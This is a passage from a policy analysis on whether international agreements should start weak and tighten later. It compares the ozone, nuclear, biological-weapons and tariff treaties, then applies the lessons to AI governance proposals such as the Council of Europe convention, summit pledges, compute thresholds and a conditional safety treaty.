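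Two problems limit what these results show. The depth score is calculated as if nothing would have changed without the treaty, so it includes changes that new technology or domestic law would have brought anyway. The sample also includes only treaties that came into force. This leaves out demanding treaties that too few countries would ratify, but few undemanding ones, so demanding treaties look more successful than they are. Even if strong treaties do achieve more where governments accept them, that is little help to a negotiator who starts weak because governments have refused a strong treaty.

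The fourteen soft agreements also resemble the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol set numerical limits with deadlines and restricted trade with non-members, contrary to two of the four recommendations. Downs's figures count against agreements that start with no real obligations, but they are much weaker evidence about agreements that start with modest binding ones.

### Why good compliance proves little

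Supporters of soft treaties often point out that governments nearly always obey the treaties they sign. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) calls this compliance record exemplary but asks how to interpret it.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answer with a story about a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes at concerts than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that those orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that they chose easy commitments.

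The same paper models two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. If one cheats on an agreement to lower them, the other abandons the agreement for a time. A 5% reduction holds if this punishment lasts two periods. Deeper reductions make cheating more tempting, as in Harstad's repeated game, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of ending the agreement permanently can sustain a reduction of only about 37%.

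Of the 50 environmental treaties, 35 had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and 10 named a specific penalty or procedure. Treaties with stronger enforcement tended to be deeper, with a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that governments want penalties before they accept costly obligations, though it doesn't prove that enforcement produced the depth.

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, is an example of an easy piece in arms control. It would have let the two countries increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also call the Mediterranean pollution agreements an embarrassing failure, because governments reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping. Peter Haas, as described earlier, views the same agreements more favourably because he makes a different guess about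 what would have happened without them.

Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty, partly because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it. This argument is weak, since many companies may have cut early because they expected the limits.

Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they expect deeper agreements to need more. Barrett warns that if negotiators leave enforcement out and can't add it later, countries may miss their targets. The ozone negotiators included trade restrictions while the required cuts were still modest, so the treaty already had a strong penalty when governments tightened the limits.

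### Treaties that began with a goal

In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) started with 696 environmental agreements on 73 issues and found 93 that set a specific, ambitious goal without a binding way to reach it. They then set aside small local problems, which left eight large ones to study.

"Starting Weak and Strengthening Later" found no costly change in policy towards the goal in five of its eight cases: marine fisheries, plant pests, desertification, smoke haze in Southeast Asia, and climate change before the Paris Agreement. The haze agreement was especially slow. Governments signed it in 2002, but Indonesia, the most important country in the region, did not ratify it until 2014, and the agreement's coordinating centre did not open until 2023.

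Policy did change on oil pollution from ships, acid rain and ozone. But Benveniste and colleagues think the goal itself could have contributed only to the changes on acid rain and ozone, mostly by encouraging governments that already wanted to act.

That is a success rate of three in eight, or two in eight if we count only successes in which the goal played some part. Even if the eight were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

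Neither this study nor Downs's gives a success rate for treaties that, like the Montreal Protocol, started with modest binding limits and an easy way to tighten them. Benveniste and colleagues set aside 111 agreements that combined an ambitious goal with binding targets. Some of these are probably the best comparisons for Montreal, but the study does not report how many later grew stronger.

### The defence of gradual treaties

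Defenders of gradual treaties reply that the alternative to a weak treaty is often no treaty. Bodansky (2012) argues in *A Tale of Two Architectures* that an incremental approach to climate change makes political sense because it gives countries time to learn from experience and come to trust the system. Sabel and Victor, writing for the Stanley Center, welcomed the Paris Agreement because small groups of countries could work on particular problems, and diplomats could later combine the results into larger bargains.

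De Burca and colleagues defend a narrower version of gradualism, in which members continually revise the rules and participation is open. By that standard, a treaty whose members meet every five years and change nothing isn't a fair test.

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that most treaty violations come from vague wording, lack of capacity or the time social change takes. If so, help and discussion should work better than penalties. Downs replies that governments often choose vague wording because they can't agree. If the vagueness were accidental, they would clear it up as soon as it caused trouble. Downs adds that governments also decide how much to spend on carrying out a treaty.

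Downs also admits that a small, strict agreement is useful only if its members can achieve something without the countries they leave out. He thought the 1997 treaty banning landmines passed this test, because mines were a serious problem in many of the countries ready to sign. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but the treaty was still vulnerable to countries outside it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

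### Five treaties compared

The next table compares five well-known agreements that began weak in different ways. The biological weapons treaty, for example, banned the weapons completely but gave nobody the power to check whether countries complied.

| Subject | First obligation | Review procedure | What happened | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European air pollution | 1979: reduce pollution as far as possible | Regular meetings, with new protocols for willing countries | Binding sulphur cuts in 1985 and deeper ones in 1994 | Damage at home and cleaner energy |
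| Nuclear safeguards | 1968: inspections in countries without nuclear weapons | Conference every five years, and an agency that can propose new rules | Wider inspections from 1997 for countries that accept them | The discovery of Iraq's secret programme |
| Nuclear tests | 1963: no tests except underground | No regular reviews | A complete ban signed in 1996 but not in force | Rivalry, and a rule that lets any of 44 countries block it |
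| Biological weapons | 1972: a complete ban without inspections | Conference about every five years, by consensus | Verification talks failed in 2001 | Difficult inspections and American opposition |
| Tariffs | 1947: limits on particular tariffs | New rounds when members agree to hold them | Much lower tariffs and, from 1995, stronger enforcement | Exporters gained, and members could retaliate against cheats |

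### Sulphur cuts that countries may have wanted anyway

The 1979 convention on air pollution had no numerical limits. In 1985, 21 governments promised to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level. Britain, Europe's largest polluter, refused. In the 1994 Oslo Protocol, governments set a separate target for each country, based partly on how much acid its soils and lakes could absorb, and Britain accepted an 80% cut by 2010.

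Benveniste and colleagues report that scholars largely agree that this treaty codified what most members already planned to do, which makes it a less convincing example of starting weak than it appears on paper. Emissions of acid-forming gases in Europe fell by 45% between 1980 and 1994, but most West European countries had committed to major reductions by the time the treaty took effect in 1983. Britain changed course later, for reasons that included the end of the miners' strike, North Sea gas, clearer science and the growing Green vote.

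The economists Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta tested the depth of the Oslo targets by estimating how far each country would have cut emissions in its own interest, given the cost of the cuts and the damage it suffered. Overall, the targets required no more than that. The estimates are uncertain because it is difficult to put a price on dead forests and acid lakes. But if they are roughly right, the treaty's written obligations became much stricter without gaining depth.

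### Inspections after Iraq

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In practice, inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought one into force. But any country can refuse, and the countries that cause the most concern have a reason to. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret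 nuclear work in 2002.

The new rules came from a permanent agency with its own inspectors, lawyers and budget, rather than from the treaty's five-yearly conferences, and they followed a failure that nobody could deny. The agency still can't punish a country itself. It can only report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

### The test ban's long wait

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They promised in the treaty's preamble to seek an end to all tests, but governments took 33 years to agree on a complete ban.

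The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only if 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Montreal Protocol on ozone had a much easier condition to meet. It needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no small country could block it from taking effect.

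The unratified ban may still have had some effect. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear explosion. The treaty's organization also runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which makes a sizable test hard to hide. But most nuclear powers had stopped testing before or soon after the signing, so the treaty may not have been the main reason they stopped.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

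The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on promises and voluntary reports. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly built up a large biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the convention's procedures failed to detect this and that the world learned of it from defectors.

The discovery led to talks on verification, which began in 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and governments did not resume formal work on verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group, which is due to finish before the next review conference, to be held by 2027. As of 2026, the convention still has no inspectors.

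### Tariff cuts and the power to retaliate

Of the five agreements, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) strengthened most clearly. Twenty-three countries signed it in 1947 and exchanged commitments to limit particular tariffs. By one estimate, the main members' average tariff was then about 22%. After eight rounds of talks, the last ending in 1994, developed countries' average tariff on industrial goods was below 5%.

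Enforcement grew stronger as the trade agreement deepened. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorized sanctions only once. Since 1995, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel's ruling has stood unless every member rejected it or the loser appealed. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts of 1994 without stronger protection against cheating.

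The same paper says that changes in exchange rates, economic growth and new ideas about trade also helped reduce protection. The strengthening has not proved permanent. The round that began in 2001 never produced a full agreement. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new members, so a country that loses a case can stall it by appealing. In 2025 the United States raised many tariffs far above the limits it had accepted.

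### What separates the successes from the failures

Treaties with regular reviews haven't consistently grown stronger than those without them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have met about every five years but failed to add inspections, while GATT's members repeatedly cut tariffs without a fixed review schedule. This raises doubts about the start-weak strategy, which relies on review procedures to produce stronger rules.

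A more promising difference is whether willing governments could go ahead without the others. Countries that wanted sulphur cuts adopted them while Britain stayed out, and each country could accept wider nuclear inspections on its own. In the tariff rounds, the main trading partners could make deals without waiting for every member to offer cuts. By contrast, any of 44 countries can keep the complete nuclear test ban from taking effect, and a single government can block consensus on biological weapons.

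Changing the voting rules wouldn't necessarily have saved these two treaties. A country gains from its own cleaner air even if a neighbour refuses to cut sulphur, but it may feel less safe if it gives up nuclear tests and its rival doesn't. The negotiators probably demanded wide agreement because a partial ban was worth less to them.

A permanent body that can check compliance also seems to help. The IAEA already existed when Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered, and the shock led to stronger inspections. The discovery of the Soviet biological weapons programme was also shocking, but the biological weapons treaty had no such body, and stronger inspections didn't follow. Monitoring alone isn't enough, however, since the test ban treaty has an excellent monitoring network and still isn't in force.

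Governments can also make a weak treaty work by changing what they regulate. From 1954, countries limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check. For more than twenty years, discharges were 3 to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which kept it from mixing with oil. The United States had helped bring this about by threatening to impose its own equipment rules on every tanker entering its ports. Officials could inspect the tanks in port and detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although equipping the tankers was expensive.

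Patterns like these are easy to find in only five cases. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with success and each treaty has a 50% chance of having it. The chance that all three successes have it and both failures lack it, or the reverse, is 2 in 32, or about 6%. Someone who checks ten such features has a 48% chance of finding at least one that splits the treaties this way. The five treaties are also famous ones, not a random sample. They are better for testing claims that something always works. The biological weapons treaty, for instance, shows that regular reviews and a serious scandal don't guarantee stronger rules.

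### Whether a weak treaty delays a better one

A weak treaty could take the place of a strong one, because voters think the problem is solved and diplomats move on to other things. The 1963 partial test ban is probably the best example. That year the United States and the Soviet Union were also discussing a complete ban. One of their main disagreements was over how many inspections to allow on each other's territory each year. The Soviet Union had offered up to three, and the United States wanted seven.

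The partial ban avoided the question of inspections. It also ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, and protests against testing faded. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than they had before the treaty. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests have taken place since 1963. It's far from certain that a complete ban was possible, since the Senate might have rejected one even if the two governments had agreed on inspections. But the treaty clearly removed much of the pressure for a complete ban.

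Biological and chemical weapons offer a closer comparison. In the late 1960s governments were discussing them together, until Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. This led to the weak treaty of 1972. Governments kept negotiating over chemical weapons for another twenty years and got a much stronger treaty, which took effect in 1997. According to Wasil and colleagues, it has 193 members, and its inspectors can search any of them for evidence of banned production.

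Factors other than waiting could also explain this. A ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify, because an army needs them in large quantities, while a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs. The chemical talks also finished just after the Cold War, when inspections were easier to accept. Waiting also had a downside, since Iraq built up chemical weapons and used them against Iran in the 1980s, when only their use was illegal. Even with the weak biological treaty in place, governments spent six years working on a stronger one.

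Downs describes another kind of delay, in which countries that are ready to act wait for those that aren't. He asks what would have happened if France and Germany had tried to include Britain in the first European Community by making it weak enough for the British to accept. They might have spent years trying to change British minds while achieving very little themselves.

The ozone treaties are the strongest evidence against a general rule that weak agreements displace strong ones. Within five years, governments went from a convention with no limits to an agreement on a full phase-out. The danger stayed visible after the early agreements because the Antarctic ozone hole kept returning. The 1963 treaty, by contrast, removed the harm people feared most and left the arms race in place. A weak agreement is probably most likely to delay a better one when it relieves the most visible harm without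 dealing with the rest.

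## First agreements on AI and their provisions for tightening

Since 2023, governments have signed several first agreements on AI. Nearly all resemble the Vienna Convention of 1985 more than the Montreal Protocol, because they contain no numerical limit that a later meeting could tighten.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The first legally binding AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization with 46 member countries. Its framework convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses, though they don't have to ban any.

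The treaty exempts much of what worries people about advanced AI. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect national security. It also mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, so a company could probably train a much more powerful model without coming under the treaty until it made the model available.

Each government also decides how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them directly. Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures", and the European Union has said it will rely on its existing AI Act. A government can revise its declaration at any time. As with a Paris climate pledge, it can tighten its own commitment but not anyone else's. Here, however, it can also loosen its commitment.

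The conference of the parties has no fixed schedule and meets when necessary, or when most of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, ask for a meeting. Each party must report on its progress within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can propose an amendment, but it takes effect only if the Committee of Ministers approves it and every party accepts it. A single party can therefore block an amendment for everyone, which no party to the ozone treaty can do.

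Requiring every party to accept an amendment makes tightening harder as membership grows. Suppose each party independently has a 95% chance of accepting. The chance that all accept is 77% with five parties (0.95⁵) and 34% with 21.

Governments that want stricter rules could avoid this problem by writing a separate protocol for themselves, as European countries did with sulphur. The preamble allows for further instruments, but the treaty does not list subjects or set dates for them.

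The Council of Europe began work on its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2019, but the convention isn't yet in force. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's record of the treaty on Overheid.nl. It can take effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council member countries, and a wait of at least three months. Even if the four further ratifications needed had come the next day, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

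The United States signed the treaty in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. Critics object to the treaty's exceptions for private and military activities, according to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*. The treaty probably requires little change from the EU, its only party so far, because the EU plans to meet the treaty's obligations concerning companies through a law it had already passed.

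### Summit promises and the Paris Call

International AI summits have produced only voluntary promises. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that they urgently needed to understand the risks of the most advanced AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Seoul the next year, countries promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks and to link their national AI safety institutes. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to publish the levels of risk they would not accept, but each company chooses its own levels and can change them.

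These summits have no voting rule, and each host shapes the agenda. Their most useful product may be a scientific report on AI safety that came out of the Bletchley meeting and had contributors from 33 countries by January 2025. The report serves some of the same purposes as the ozone panels, but no government has to propose new limits in response.

In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France held talks in Paris and online with about 50 participants, including heads of government and leaders of AI companies (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). On 9 November the French presidency published the resulting declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate",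 shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways to shut systems down. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The promises therefore cover some leading American companies but not the US government, which could make those companies keep them. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring the United States and China into the discussion, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could block a proposal.

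On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The call is not binding. The Council of Europe needed about five years to prepare its convention, so a year is probably enough only for a short text that leaves most details for later. If so, the procedure for adding those details would matter more than the first obligations.

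Any serious limit would need both the United States and China. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a narrow promise that was probably easy to make. More recent contacts have been less friendly. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). American security agencies have since accused six Chinese companies of using it on an industrial scale. Governments can negotiate a settlement to such a dispute, but it would not give them a shared safety limit.

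### Conventions that list their protocols in advance

A framework convention can go decades without gaining substantive commitments. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine how such a convention might work for AI. They recommend that governments list the likely protocols in the convention itself, with a timeline for negotiating each one. They also recommend specifying the means of verification at the start, creating an institution to carry it out, and offering countries access to markets and a share of AI's benefits to encourage them to join.

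A timeline lets everyone see when governments are late, but it doesn't make them agree, as the long wait for a complete nuclear test ban shows.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, on subjects that range from sharing AI's benefits to its military use. They would begin with one on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk of causing a global catastrophe:

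- Systems with negligible risk would face no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards.
- Developers could build systems with higher but tolerable risk only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until better safeguards existed.

Under this plan, the convention would start weak, but its first protocol would be demanding. Unusually, the protocol's rules could also tighten without a vote or a ratification. A council of governments would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would keep updating its assessment of how risky each type of system was. If the commission moved a type of model into a higher risk tier, developers of those models would face stricter rules.

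The risk is difficult to estimate. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear plants, where the chance of severe damage to the core typically has to be below one in 10,000 a year. There is no accepted method for calculating such a figure for an AI model. They suggest that regulators use the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. But if experts' estimates run from one in a million to one in a hundred, the officials who decide which experts are reasonable will in effect set the limit, and governments will fight over who appoints those officials.

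The two proposals also differ on how much to settle at the start. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving most new institutions to later protocols so that agreement can be reached quickly, whereas Villalobos and Maas want the body that verifies compliance from the beginning. The history of weapons treaties supports Villalobos and Maas, since nuclear inspections, which were backed by a permanent agency, grew stronger, while inspections for biological weapons never began.

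### A treaty whose limits depend on test results

A first agreement can also include the conditions for stricter controls. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and it requires large numbers of chips that inspectors can count.

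Developers above a set threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. If a national AI safety institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, its government would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would at first require little of developers beyond the audits, but it could become very strict without new negotiations.

Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for the threshold in international agreements ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and a US executive order under President Biden, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes choose the number and revise it. The EU law and the American order provide some precedent, since both delegated revisions to officials.

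The pause depends on tests that are still unreliable. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results. The burden of proof therefore matters. Scholefield and colleagues want developers to have to convince institutes that a model's risk is acceptable. But governments would have to order a pause only once an institute had determined that the risk was unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institute. Many models would probably get inconclusive results, which would meet neither standard.

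National loyalty is another problem. An institute may be able to examine a model's inner workings only if a company in its own country developed it. American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's models, and each country would have to trust the other's verdict.

### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. These limits would loosen over time, whereas those on CFCs tightened. Companies would give up nothing immediately if the first limit were above their present models. But if nobody could show adequate safeguards, the limit would stay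 in place.

The measure they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models work with pieces of words.) A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. A lower number means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

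Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects its use as a measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

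A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could lead companies to improve their models in ways the limit doesn't cover, much as the ozone treaty's limits on CFCs drove producers to HCFCs. Reinforcement learning, for instance, can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way. The companies would then have to agree on a second measure while some of them were already benefiting from the gap in the first.

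### An AI agreement on the ozone pattern

None of these texts or proposals closely resembles the ozone treaty, which had modest binding limits, regular expert reports and a quick way to change the limits. An AI version might begin by requiring developers to register every training run above 10²⁶ operations, protect the finished model from theft, and let outside auditors test it before release. Those duties are modest, but they would cost companies something, and other governments could check whether companies complied.

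An assessment panel could report every six months on four subjects:

1. What the most capable models can do, including any dangerous abilities.
2. Serious incidents, and how close they came to causing greater harm.
3. Which safeguards and tests work, much as the ozone technology panel reported on substitutes.
4. How much compute a developer now needs to reach a fixed level of ability.

The panel's main problem would be getting information. Scientists could measure chlorine in the air without DuPont's help, but the best evidence about a new model is on its developer's computers. The first agreement should therefore oblige developers to give the panel data, because the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer it. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new organizations, adds that a panel on advanced AI could become politicized. It also notes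 that scientists had been assessing the climate internationally for almost two decades before governments set up their climate panel, and that experts agree less about some of the risks of AI.

The next table shows how governments might change the rules after a report. The ozone column uses the timetable for the 1990 London meeting, which came ten months after the panels reported. In the faster version, governments have a month to study a proposal, then vote online and wait two months.

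| Change | Method | Time at the ozone pace | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, required tests and the rule for counting compute | Two-thirds vote that binds every party | 18 months | 3 months |
| International inspections, military systems or a ban on some kinds of training | Amendment that binds only countries that ratify it | 35 months | Willing governments apply it before ratification |

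Better algorithms would make even the fast version struggle. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall after t months to

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8)

just to cover models of the same ability. That is 7.7 × 10²⁵ after three months, 2.1 × 10²⁵ after 18 months and 4.8 × 10²⁴ after 35 months. A change made at the ozone pace would arrive when developers could match the original model with about a fifth of the compute.

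A fixed compute threshold lets steadily more capable models escape the rules, whereas a fixed limit on CFCs stayed equally strict. Much of the tightening in an AI agreement would therefore only keep the rules from getting weaker.

One solution is to lower the threshold automatically, by about 23% every three months, unless two-thirds of governments vote to stop. Governments that wanted a weaker rule would then have to win that majority. Scholefield and colleagues report that other researchers have proposed reviewing thresholds at least once a year, or as often as every couple of months. But a falling threshold would eventually cover universities and small companies, and inspectors would find it harder to keep track of all the developers. A company that expected a lower threshold could also start its training run early, so governments would have to decide whether the new rule applied to runs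 already under way.

The rule for counting compute could become as large a loophole as the feedstock exemption. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the compute used for a model's initial training or also the compute used for later training and for answering questions. If the treaty counted only initial training, companies could shift compute to later stages such as reinforcement learning. Distillation poses a similar problem because a developer can copy much of a strong model's ability with far less compute than the original required. Negotiators should therefore put the counting rule in an annex that governments can change by vote, rather than in a definition that only an amendment can change.

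National legislatures may not accept rules that change without their approval. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that a later decision by the ozone treaty's members was not enforceable law in the United States. The case concerned exemptions for methyl bromide, not an adjustment, but it shows why a government might need its legislature to authorize it in advance to accept later changes. The US Senate would probably want limits on how far the threshold could move without its consent.

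Choosing the voting rule is a harder problem. If every country had one vote, countries with no advanced AI developers could outvote the United States and China, which might then leave. If the majority also had to represent half of the world's compute, as the Montreal Protocol first required with consumption, a country with more than half could block any change alone. Requiring separate majorities among the leading AI countries and among the rest would be fairer, but if the leading group included only the United States and China, both would have to agree. For the most important limits, voting would save time on ratification, but either country could still block a change.

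The ozone negotiators pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those that didn't, and AI negotiators could do the same with advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Restricting chip sales might persuade countries that depend on imported chips to join. It would put less pressure on China, because the United States has already restricted sales of its best chips there and China is building up its own chip industry. Offering to relax those restrictions might do more to persuade China, but relaxing them would give Chinese developers more of the compute that the agreement was meant to control.

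## Whether AI leaves time to start weak

An AI agreement that began with modest duties and tightened later would be good enough only if four things were true:

1. Governments can reach a weak agreement now.
2. They will tighten it.
3. They will tighten it before AI causes serious harm.
4. People can bear or undo any harm that happens in the meantime.

If each of these had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Starting weak could still be the better choice at low odds, because governments might never sign a strict agreement either. A 6% chance of success is worse than pursuing a strict agreement with a 10% chance of being signed and working, but better than pursuing one with a 2% chance.

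### What governments would sign now

Governments have already signed several AI texts without numerical limits, so they could clearly reach an agreement like the Vienna Convention. It is much less clear that the United States and China would accept an equivalent of the 1987 cut in CFCs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would look like. The lack of such agreement is a serious obstacle to limits on the leading developers, though less of an obstacle to rules on reporting.

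What governments will accept can change quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which influential people seriously considered handing nuclear technology to an international body. A frightening AI incident might start a similar period. If a weak agreement were already in place, with inspectors and a meeting schedule, it could help governments use the opportunity. But signing a weak agreement during such a period could waste the opportunity, as the partial test ban of 1963 probably did.

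### How many of ozone's advantages AI shares

Whether governments would tighten an AI agreement depends largely on whether they would have the advantages the ozone negotiators had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors, and affects competition more immediately.

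Scientists agree less about the risks of AI than they did about ozone depletion after 1988. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Companies also hold much of the best evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A government deciding whether to accept a burdensome limit would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

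AI does have few producers at the frontier. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, while a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years. But better algorithms lower the compute needed, so each year more companies can do what only the leaders could do before, which did not happen with CFC factories.

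Output is much harder to measure. A tonne of CFC-12 is the same in any country, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale that measures improvement in equal units, as Celsius does for temperature. An update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of this measure changed by less than 10% regardless of how the analysis treated uncertainty about the human times. The horizons themselves were less reliable. An error as large as the typical difference between human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is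 about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. Negotiators could therefore rely more safely on the measured pace of improvement than on any particular horizon.

AI has no obvious substitute. Someone who gave up CFCs still had a working refrigerator. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, developers could still build AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars, but these systems can't replace a general assistant. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The question was hypothetical, but the answers give no sign of a close substitute.

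A better equivalent might be a way to make powerful general models safe. A limit could then encourage safety research, much as the 1987 treaty encouraged research on refrigerants. But chemists in 1987 had a list of promising molecules, whereas Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that many people in AI consider provably safe systems unachievable.

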